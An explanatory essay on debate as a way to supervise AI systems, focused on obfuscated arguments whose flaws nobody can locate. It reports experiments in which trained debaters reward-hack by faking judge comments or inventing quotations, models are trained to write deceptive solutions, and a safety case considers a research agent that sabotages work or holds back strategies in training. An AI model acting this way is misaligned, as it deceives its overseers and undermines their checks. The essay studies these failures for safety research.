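The suggested solution is to write out every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a small program confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Because the program checks every step, it does not matter how well an error is hidden. The lower bound does not apply, since it concerns questions to a black box, and anyone can read the program's rules. As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out the whole argument, but she no longer needs an opponent to search it for errors or a person to judge the disputed step.

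Formal checking also helps a judge distinguish the two arguments about RSA-2048 that were hard to tell apart. Bob can formally prove the theorem behind his primality test, and a computer can repeat the few thousand multiplications in the test. Alice cannot formally prove that neither of her two intervals contains a factor, because one of them does. She also can no longer assert a subclaim and wait for Bob to find the mistake, because formal checking requires her to prove it.

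AI systems can now write such proofs for major results. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, they also released formal versions for computers to check. A reader can find out whether the theorem is true without following the argument or trusting the system that found it.

The computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement means what people think it means. VP, for example, consists of families of polynomials that small arithmetic circuits can compute. A circuit may use an intermediate result several times, whereas a formula has to recompute it each time. If the formal definition of VP accidentally allowed only formulas, the computer would accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem. The Lean proof about doubly-efficient debate has a deliberate gap of this kind, because its formal statement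 leaves out how the debaters produce random numbers together.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and a single wrong definition can spoil the result. But the definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people can read all of them. They can also test the definitions by asking for formal proofs of known results, such as that VP contains the determinant. If a known result doesn't follow from the definitions, something is wrong with them.

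Formal checking helps most when the part that needs human judgement is small. A claim that a program has no security holes can have a formal proof if people can write down what counts as a hole. Nobody has a formal definition of an acceptable clause, so people would still have to judge all 1,000 clauses in the contract.

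## Tests with language models

After the physics debates of 2019 and 2020, other researchers tested whether a weak judge answers more accurately after hearing two sides debate, first with human debaters and then with language models. Such a debate can reveal an obfuscated argument only if it also meets the conditions that Barnes and Christiano set out in 2020: the argument has only a few flaws, it is too long to search, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. In most of the experiments, a debater who looked for the flaw could probably have found it.

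### Debates about a hidden text

The early studies gave the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about long stories. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. In a comparison setup called consultancy, judges questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was right.

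In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this work, the speaker reports that judges answered correctly about 84% of the time after a debate, roughly ten percentage points more often than after consultancy. They were confident and wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions.

Michael and colleagues had no success with GPT-4 as a debater, but Khan and others got better results from language models in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine, their model judges were right 76% of the time after debates between models trained to persuade, compared with 54% without a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges also became more accurate when the debaters trained by arguing against copies of themselves.

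A false claim about a story is easy to refute if you have the story. Suppose Alice says that the captain never went back to the ship. If Bob doesn't remember, he can reread the story, which takes a person 45 minutes at most, and quote the sentence in which the captain goes back. The argument also can't grow much longer than the story because, as the speaker points out, debaters in a very long debate end up quoting the whole text, and the judge can read that instead.

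Michael and colleagues blame "obfuscating" for 52% of the judges' errors in consultancy, but they use the word to mean that the adviser kept the relevant evidence from the judge. The adviser knew where that evidence was, and an opponent with access to the story could have quoted it. In debates, 46% of the errors came from mistakes by the honest debater. They expect these mistakes to disappear as debaters become more skilled, but greater skill would not help against an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can feasibly locate.

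*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. It used nine sets of 128 questions, covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. But when no text was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

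These questions hardly test obfuscation either. A school mathematics problem takes perhaps ten steps, and a debater who suspects a mistake can redo them all. On the hardest science questions, neither debater may know the answer, but then Bob does not know that Alice's conclusion is false and may share her mistake.

These experiments leave out questions whose answers can be proved only by going through an exponential number of cases. According to the speaker, this kind of debate fails on such questions, and researchers would have to return to the recursive debates proposed in 2018, after solving their remaining theoretical problems.

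### Solutions written to deceive

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write wrong solutions that look right. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated two steps:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, to convince the verifier. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned its reward for solutions that were correct and convincing. In its "sneaky" role, it earned its reward for solutions that were incorrect and convincing.

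The sneaky prover's flaws became subtler over successive rounds. GPT-4 rated more of the steps in its solutions as correct, and people working under time pressure judged those solutions less accurately. The same training made the helpful solutions easier for people to judge and the verifier harder to fool.

These results show that a reward can push a model towards errors that are harder to find, and that errors which fool a small model also tend to fool people. But Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the sneaky prover for being wrong, which no developer would do with a real assistant. They also showed the checker every step, so a person with more time could redo the calculation. With the argument about RSA-2048, a person could not find out which interval contains the factor by spending more time on it.

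### Training debaters against a weaker judge

The 2018 proposal was a method for training AI systems, but most early studies had existing models debate without training them further. In 2026, several groups trained the debaters by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

Wells and others trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism.

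Kenton and colleagues ran a similar experiment on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether her final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers trained one model to play both roles and kept the judge fixed. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

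With debate, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%. It was 72.6% when she trained on the judge's verdicts without Bob, and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the fairly small gap between those two results.

The difference grew as training continued. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. Almost a third of the way through training, such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions. With Bob as her opponent, she did not develop this habit, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

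In early trials, Bob won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited his critiques to 150 words, though they acknowledge that this can keep him from explaining a subtle error. When they also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they care little about Bob's honesty because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They want Bob to attack as hard as a defence lawyer, even if that means lying. This works if the judge can check Bob's accusations, but not if Bob can say only that there must be an error somewhere.

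In a side experiment closer to the obfuscated arguments problem, the researchers trained Bob on the correct answers, and he learned to recognise wrong solutions. When they instead rewarded him for leading the judge to the true verdict, he improved only slowly. So he learned to recognise a false conclusion more easily than he learned to show that it was false. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy, and they do not report whether Bob could point to the false step. Because the judge ruled on the final answer, Bob could also recognise a wrong solution by solving the problem himself, without finding the flaw in Alice's reasoning.

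### Does a better critic help?

In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training without changing any model. For each question, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then gave more weight to the solutions, critiques and replies that did best with the judge, much as training would. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles.

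Selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming questions. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable gain over using ordinary ones.

This could mean that an ordinary critique already exposes most errors, or that none of the 50 critiques finds the errors that remain. The first explanation fits the programming questions and visual puzzles better, because accuracy there came close to its maximum once critics and replies were added. Arcadia Alignment suggest trying harder questions. They also note that their critics had no private space to think, so a critic would often list several supposed flaws and retract them before reaching a real one. By then, the judge had stopped trusting it.

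How much a critic helps also depends on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats consultancy only when the weak judge is above a certain level of ability. An earlier version of the paper recommends checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That check would not rule out obfuscation, because Bob would pass it in the factoring debate and still lose.

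Debate can make a judge less accurate. Elasky and Nakasako had two models each propose a program and argue for it. After these debates, the judge accepted wrong programs 90% of the time, compared with 30% when it saw the programs without the arguments. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdict was right only 11% of the time. The theorems about debate assume one honest debater, so they do not cover this case.

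### A first attempt at prover-estimator debate

None of these experiments used a protocol designed to resist obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first complete attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. In this protocol, Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims instead of picking the false one.

In the debates, Alice defended an answer to a multiple-choice question about a long story. Larger models stood in for the human judge, and a majority of several checks decided each final claim. Alice and Bob started as copies of a one-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards.

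Neither Alice nor Bob learned to play. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, while Alice's average reward was mostly negative and her behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In one debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though he had the story.

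Guan and Hou conclude that current training methods do not necessarily teach models to be honest, even in a game where honesty is the best strategy. They consider this a structural problem rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because their Alice could not split a question into related parts and so was not yet playing the game that the theorem describes. The failure is still notable, because Bob's task was easier than it would be in practice. They trained him on the correct answers to the subclaims, which people could not supply for questions beyond their own abilities.

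The experiment does not show whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say they built no test with deliberately hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. They also kept the debates short to save computing power, which excluded the long chains of subclaims in which the problem arises.

Brown-Cohen and Irving warned in 2025 that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for practical training. They suggested keeping only its main features, such as letting Bob express uncertainty about where a mistake lies.

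### Errors that one model plants and another must find

Other researchers have trained models to find errors planted by an opponent. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky generator" writes a subtly wrong step into a solution, and a critic judges the step. The critic gains a point if it judges correctly and loses one if it doesn't. The generator has the opposite goal, so each has to improve as the other does.

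*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes a version in which one model plays both parts. The model first corrupts a short stretch of a correct chain of reasoning, then has to continue from the corrupted version and still reach the right answer.

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) adds false accusations. A helpful critic points out the error in a wrong solution, while a misleading critic invents an error in a correct one. The model that wrote the solution isn't told which critic it faces and must either keep or change its answer.

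These games teach skills that an honest debater needs, but each one makes the flaw easier to find than it would be in an obfuscated argument. The planted error is local, and the critic has the surrounding steps. The model that planted the error also knows where it is, unlike Alice in the factoring debate. Even the misleading critic has to name a particular error, which the other model can check.

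### Critics for mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs are a harder test because one invalid step can ruin pages of correct reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier model to list the problems in proofs written in ordinary mathematical language and to predict the scores experts had given them. The experts gave a proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed.

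They noticed that this training let the verifier earn the full reward on a wrong proof by giving it a low score and inventing errors, without knowing where the real flaw was. They trained a second model to check whether the listed errors existed and justified the score. By this model's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Li and colleagues describe this as debate-like training, because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

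The high ratings suggest that when the verifier recognised that a proof was flawed, it could usually identify the flaw. This is encouraging because obfuscation depends on a gap between those two abilities. But the proofs in this measurement came from a model that had not yet been trained against the verifier, so it had no practice in writing flaws the verifier would miss.

Shao and colleagues later trained a proof-writing model on the verifier's scores. On the hardest problems, the model kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached a revision limit. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the final score didn't come from the verifier.

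Repeated checking works well if every check has a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is 10%, a flawed proof passes all 64 checks about 0.1% of the time. With a 1% chance, the proof passes 53% of the time, and with a 0.1% chance, 94% of the time. These figures assume the checks are independent, but checks by the same model may all miss the same error.

In the last two rounds of training, the researchers also replaced the human experts with repeated automatic checks. If no check found a genuine error, they labelled the proof correct and used it to train the verifier. A proof with a well-hidden flaw could therefore have trained the verifier to accept similar proofs and reward the proof-writer for producing them. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, so this probably did not happen often with competition problems. Experts can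 check a solution to such a problem by reading a few pages, but they cannot do this for the arguments that recursive debate is meant to handle.

### What a safety case would have to show

Developers would need stronger evidence before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what that evidence might be. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the argument for safety has four parts:

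1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. Further training during use keeps the share of errors small.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The second claim depends on a protocol that resists obfuscation. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every branch of the argument and asks a simulated human judge about each one. This procedure is too large to run, but it would find the flaw in an obfuscated argument because it would reach every leaf. A debate follows only one branch. It is trusted because it resembles the full procedure, but the two will give different answers if Alice can win with obfuscated arguments.

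Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for a mathematical proof that the debate comes close to the full procedure, whichever protocol the company uses. They had in mind prover-estimator debate, whose theorem covers only stable arguments. They left the evidence blank for the claim that small errors would not change the procedure's answers, because they did not yet know how to support it.

They also want evidence that training can find the honest strategy, which may be hard if spelling out what a system has learned from examples takes a very large argument tree.

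Buhl and colleagues identify another gap, which they call exploration guarantees. A model might avoid certain strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. For example, Bob might never try an objection that would expose Alice. They suggest several possible checks, such as keeping Alice fixed and training Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. But this check would not detect an obfuscated argument, because Bob could not feasibly locate the flaw even with further training, and Alice's reward would stay high.

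The sketch also requires reliable human judgement at the leaves, which researchers could test by running trial debates on questions with known answers. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind. In the same year, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind survey of safety research, listed obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems of debate.

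### Whether training favours hidden flaws

Training can produce obfuscated arguments even if the debater doesn't plan them, because it reinforces whatever wins, and a false argument is more likely to win if its flaw is hard to find.

Suppose Alice writes 100 false arguments, and the judge accepts every argument that Bob fails to refute. Bob could find the flaw in 90 of the 100 but not in the other 10. If he exposes half of the 90, the judge accepts 55 false arguments, of which 10, or 18%, have a flaw that Bob cannot find. If he improves and exposes 80 of the 90, the judge accepts only 20, but half of them have such a flaw. A better critic thus reduces the total reward for false arguments, but a larger share of the remaining reward goes to obfuscated ones.

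Correct arguments earn rewards too, and they may be easier to learn. Kenton and colleagues tested this by instructing Alice to give wrong final answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy rose to about the usual level. They suspect that solving the problems was an easier way to win than defending mistakes. This is good evidence about competition problems, which Alice can learn to solve, but weaker evidence about questions where she cannot find the answer or where no argument for the true answer can survive Bob's attacks.

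The tricks that debaters have learned so far are crude. Alice impersonated the judge, and Bob wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against her. Anyone who reads the debate can spot these tricks. Kirchner and colleagues produced subtler errors, but only by directly rewarding such errors.

Subtler tactics may also have gone unnoticed because researchers did not measure them. Kenton and colleagues tracked the accuracy of Alice and the judge, and Arcadia Alignment tracked the accuracy of the chosen solutions, but neither group reports whether the flaws in accepted wrong solutions became harder to find as the pressure to win increased. Researchers could test this by collecting accepted wrong solutions from early and late in training and comparing how much computation a fresh critic needs to find the errors.

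Alice also had little opportunity to obfuscate in these experiments because she had to write out her whole solution, a step that recursive debate does not require. Arcadia Alignment plans to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting problems into simpler subclaims.

Researchers could use factoring to test directly whether a debater learns obfuscation in training. They could multiply pairs of large primes, keep the factors secret, and, for each product, randomly assign Alice to argue that it is prime or composite. They would know which of her subclaims was false, but neither debater could find out. If Alice began to win by dividing the possible factors into intervals, she would have learned obfuscation without being taught it. The researchers could then let her choose her own answer and see whether she still used obfuscation when she could win by telling the truth.

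## The Gish gallop and the cost of answering many claims

An honest debater can also lose to arguments whose flaws are easy to find, if there are too many to answer in the time allowed. This tactic is usually called the Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research in the United States who argued against evolution in public debates. He had taken part in well over 300 of them by March 1994, according to *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994).

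The name comes from Eugenie Scott, the founding executive director of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) used it for a debate format in which the creationist talks for 45 minutes or an hour while the scientist has to listen. It now usually means the tactic itself, which Scott described in a 2023 newspaper column quoted by NCSE as pouring out information, "accurate or not", that the opponent cannot possibly refute in the time available.

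One of Scott's examples shows why the answers take so long. A creationist can say in one sentence that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, admitted that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The scientist then has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a famous scientist's word does not settle a question. Many listeners also need some basic biology before they can follow the explanation. Scott writes that even if the scientist deals with several such claims, the audience is left thinking "Yeah, but" and wondering why the scientist didn't answer the others.

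### Ten seconds to claim, a hundred to answer

Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, stated this imbalance as a rule in January 2013, after watching Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio attack each other on a talk show. Brandolini's law states that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it. According to the Wikipedia entry quoted in *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), the law became popular after a picture of one of Brandolini's presentations appeared on Twitter in 2014. The tenfold figure is an informal observation that was never measured, and the true ratio varies widely. Correcting a wrong date takes about as long as stating it, but answering the claim that "there are no transitional fossils" may take a whole lecture.

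Suppose refuting a false claim takes exactly ten times as long as making one. If Alice makes 30 false claims at 10 seconds each, she needs 5 minutes. Bob needs 100 seconds to refute each one, or 50 minutes for all of them. If he also gets 5 minutes, he can answer three claims and leaves 27 unanswered. A longer debate doesn't help him as long as both sides get the same time. With an hour each, Alice can make 360 claims and Bob can answer 36.

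Scott proposed debates on a few agreed topics, with short turns. The creationist would speak for ten minutes on one topic, the scientist would reply for five, and the creationist would have two minutes to respond. They would then swap roles for the next topic. The restriction to one topic probably matters more than the short turns, because claims about the same topic often share a mistake that Bob can correct once. With short turns alone, Alice could still fit 60 claims into ten minutes, and Bob could answer only three. Scott reports that the Institute for Creation Research refused to debate whenever anyone offered it this format.

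### When silence counts as agreement

How much the 27 unanswered claims hurt Bob depends on the rules. In American policy debate, two teams of students argue for and against a change in government policy. Many speak extremely fast to make more arguments than their opponents can answer, which is called spreading, from "speed" and "reading". *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013), a textbook from the National Speech & Debate Association, recommends asking the other team for its written pages, because at top speed it becomes "next to impossible" to understand a speech by ear.

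The schedule adds to the pressure. The team opposing the change gives two speeches in a row, 13 minutes in total, and the next speaker has 5 minutes to answer both. If the opposing team makes one argument every 30 seconds, the speaker has less than 12 seconds to answer each one. Smelko and Smelko also offer a coaches' rule of thumb, not based on a count of results, that a team will or should lose 90% of the time if it fails to answer one solid, well-supported argument in an important early speech. They advise students not to ask opponents about an argument the opponents failed to answer, since the question would give them a chance to answer it.

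One tournament's *General Debate Judge Guide* requires judges to treat an unanswered argument as valid even if they disagree with it. This keeps their own opinions out of the decision, but it also lets Alice win with claims the judge knows are false. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses a similar rule for debates between language models, counting unanswered arguments as conceded.

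Other leagues reject the rule. *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* (2024), from the Christian debate league NCFCA, advises judges not to expect an answer to every argument. A team may ignore a minor point if a more important one outweighs it. Bob can then spend his five minutes on the three claims that matter most, although he still has to convince the judge that those three matter most.

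### Do more claims persuade more people?

Outside a tournament, nobody has to count an unanswered claim as true, but a large number of claims may still impress people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. Each model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade them.

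The most effective instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points when models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The claims also became less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, the same instruction reduced GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56%. But falsehoods did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and persuaded people no better. The errors may therefore be a by-product of asking for so many facts.

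*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters did. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If Bob spent 100 seconds on each claim, he would need just over an hour to answer them all.

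The researchers then limited the AI systems to human speed and message length. This reduced their claims to about 12 per conversation and eliminated their 4.1-point lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. This is good evidence that the volume of text matters, but the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters were just as persuasive with only four or five claims per conversation.

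Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Most of the persuasion had also worn off five to ten months later. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders.

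Another large study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), casts doubt on the value of packing in facts. Its two experiments, on immigration and the minimum wage, involved 19,145 people and seven models from 2025. The researchers gave the models the same kind of instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. In the second experiment, the instruction slightly increased the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 17 to 20 percentage points, but reduced that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The researchers rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims, so their result does not directly contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that packing in facts makes only some models more persuasive.

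In all these experiments, the listener had no expert to answer the claims, so the results show how a one-sided stream of claims affects people, but not how persuasive it would be if an opponent responded.

### Making answers cheaper

Policy debaters cope with spreading by writing their answers in advance, which works because the same arguments keep coming up. A prepared answer has a label of one or two words, a one-sentence summary and a quotation from a source, so it takes far less time than an improvised explanation.

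In 2019, two researchers at the University of Erfurt applied a similar idea to science denial. They used a scheme that sorts arguments against vaccination into five topics, such as safety and effectiveness, and five techniques, such as citing fake experts or demanding the impossible. A speaker needs only five answers, one for each technique, and can reuse them in debates about other subjects, such as climate change. If Alice's 30 claims all rely on these techniques, Bob can explain the five techniques in a little over eight minutes instead of spending 50 minutes on the individual claims.

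The researchers tested both kinds of answer in six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Participants read or heard a science denier, who in five of the experiments argued against vaccination. A defender of science then replied with facts, exposed the denier's technique, did both, or did not appear. If the denier demanded a 100% safe vaccine, for example, the defender could describe the vaccine's safety record or point out that not even aspirin is 100% safe.

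The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Exposing the technique improved people's attitudes and their intentions to act by about 0.31 standard deviations compared with not exposing it. Replying with facts improved attitudes by 0.21 and intentions by 0.33. These effects were modest, and doing both brought no clear additional benefit. Even with a reply, the debate usually left people with a worse opinion of vaccination than before.

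These results support exposing a denier's technique as an alternative that takes less work than answering every claim. But in the researchers' published example, the denier made only one main argument, and the defender had enough time to answer it. The experiments therefore do not show whether five general answers would satisfy an audience that had just heard 30 claims and still had objections.

Scott turned down every invitation to a formal debate with creationists and urged other scientists to consider doing the same. The Erfurt researchers agree that refusing is best if it gets the event cancelled. If the denier will speak anyway, it is better to have someone there to reply.

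Bob might also try to make his answers as short and catchy as Alice's claims. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* (Little and Sulik, 2025) studied replies to the question "why are there still monkeys?", which opponents of evolution spread online. Some replies explained the mistake literally, while others mimicked the question with an analogy. Participants in the United States found the literal explanations clearer and more persuasive, which gives Bob little reason to replace them with analogies. However, participants only rated the replies, so the study does not show which ones change people's minds.

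### Too little time, or no idea where to look

A recursive debate removes most of the advantage of a gallop because Bob doesn't have to answer every claim. Suppose Alice makes 30 false claims and has to defend whichever one he disputes. He picks the easiest one to refute, spends 100 seconds on it and wins. Adding more false claims only gives him more to choose from. Even a judge who checked claims at random would soon find a false one.

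The rules must prevent Alice from abandoning a claim once Bob has refuted it. If she says that any one of her 30 claims would prove her case, Bob can reply in a single sentence that all of them fail, and the judge can make her defend the strongest one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how broad claims like Bob's save time, because an opponent can try to disprove them later in the debate.

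Half-truths are harder to answer than false statements. Gould did criticise the idea that evolution is always gradual, so Bob would lose if he disputed the quotation. He can still win, but he has to explain why the quotation doesn't show that evolution did not happen. The physics debates allowed for this by letting debaters challenge whether a set of true claims supported the answer.

None of this helps against an obfuscated argument. Alice's case that RSA-2048 is prime begins with two claims, so Bob has plenty of time to answer, but he doesn't know where to look for the flaw. Another 50 minutes would be enough for him to refute all 30 claims in the gallop, because he already knows what is wrong with them, but it would not help him find a factor of RSA-2048.

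This difference matters more when both debaters are AI systems. If one debater can make 37 claims in a conversation, its opponent can answer all 37 just as quickly, so it is the human judge who runs short of time. Recursive debate solves that problem by showing the judge only one disputed claim, but even two very fast debaters may be unable to find a hidden flaw. Many real disputes fall between these two cases. For example, an expert may know how to check a published result but need months to do it.

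## Scientific errors that are costly to find

Faulty proofs and false findings sometimes stand for years, even though a scientist who doubts a published result can take as long as necessary to answer it. Refuting them takes effort, as Brandolini's law suggests, but the kind of work varies from case to case, and critics rarely face anything like an obfuscated argument.

### Kempe's colour swaps

In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, the proof won him great acclaim, and he published two improved versions. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the proof was wrong.

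Kempe started from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He removed such a country, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and then put the country back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free. If they used all four, he had to free one by recolouring part of the map.

The proof is correct for the case where the removed country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. A chain runs from the red neighbour through every connected country that is red or green. If this chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the removed country. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it closes a ring through the removed country that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue–yellow chain from the blue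 neighbour then cannot reach the yellow one, so swapping those two colours in that chain frees blue.

The mistake is in the case of five neighbours, say red, blue, red, green and yellow in order. In the hardest version, a blue–green chain links the blue neighbour to the green one, and a blue–yellow chain links it to the yellow one. Kempe made two swaps:

1. The blue–green ring separates the second red neighbour from the yellow one, so he swapped red and yellow on the chain from that red neighbour.
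2. The blue–yellow ring separates the first red neighbour from the green one, so he swapped red and green on the chain from that red neighbour.

Both red neighbours have now changed colour, so red seems free. Each swap works on its own. But the two rings can cross at a blue country, and then the red–yellow swap may turn part of the blue–yellow ring red. The red–green chain can pass through this gap and reach the green neighbour. The red–green swap then turns that neighbour red, so red is not free. Heawood found a map on which the double swap fails, and kept enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice.

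A patient reader can check this in an afternoon at most. The mistake lasted eleven years because nobody had a good reason to look for it. The theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976, so Kempe's readers could not have discovered the error by finding a map that needed a fifth colour. Kempe's proof has so few cases that a debater who suspected an error could have gone through all of them.

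### The Duke chemotherapy papers

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported that they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would help a cancer patient. They took laboratory-grown cancer cells that were especially sensitive or resistant to a drug and looked for genes whose activity differed between the two groups. The activity of the same genes in a patient's tumour was supposed to show whether the drug would work.

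Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Baggerly and Coombes, for help. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes what they found when they tried to reproduce the results. The published descriptions were too incomplete to follow, so they had to work out from the results what the Duke team must have done, an approach they call "forensic bioinformatics".

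The Duke team had posted a table for the drug doxorubicin with 8,958 rows of gene measurements, but it did not name the genes or identify the samples. Baggerly and Coombes matched every row to public data on the cells and found that the cells' "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed. One cell line in the "sensitive" group has a name that stands for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. A predictor with reversed labels would recommend the drug to the patients it would not help. Of the 122 patient samples used to test the predictions, only 84 were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant.

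The error in the list of genes for another drug, cisplatin, was even simpler. Baggerly and Coombes reconstructed it as follows:

1. They took the published genes and checked whether their activity separated sensitive from resistant cells. It did not.
2. They had seen lists shifted by one row in the team's earlier work, so they replaced each gene with the next one in the table. Two clear groups of cells appeared.
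3. They still had to find out which of 30 cell lines the Duke team had used, and on which side. They made a guess, ran the team's own software on it, and counted how many of the shifted genes came out. Then they tried all 60 ways of changing the status of one cell line, kept the best, and repeated this.
4. The count rose from 30 to 36 and then to 41 of the 45 published genes, and the resulting picture was identical to the published one.

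The other four genes never appeared in the software's output. The Duke team had singled them out as biologically interesting, and two of them were not on the chip used for the measurements.

The third step shows why finding this flaw took a lot of work but was feasible. Each of the 30 cell lines could be sensitive, resistant or unused, which makes about 200 trillion combinations. But a nearly correct guess matched more genes than a bad one, so Baggerly and Coombes could use each attempt to choose the next. Bob has no such guidance in the debate about RSA-2048, because he learns no more from dividing by a number close to a factor than from dividing by one far away.

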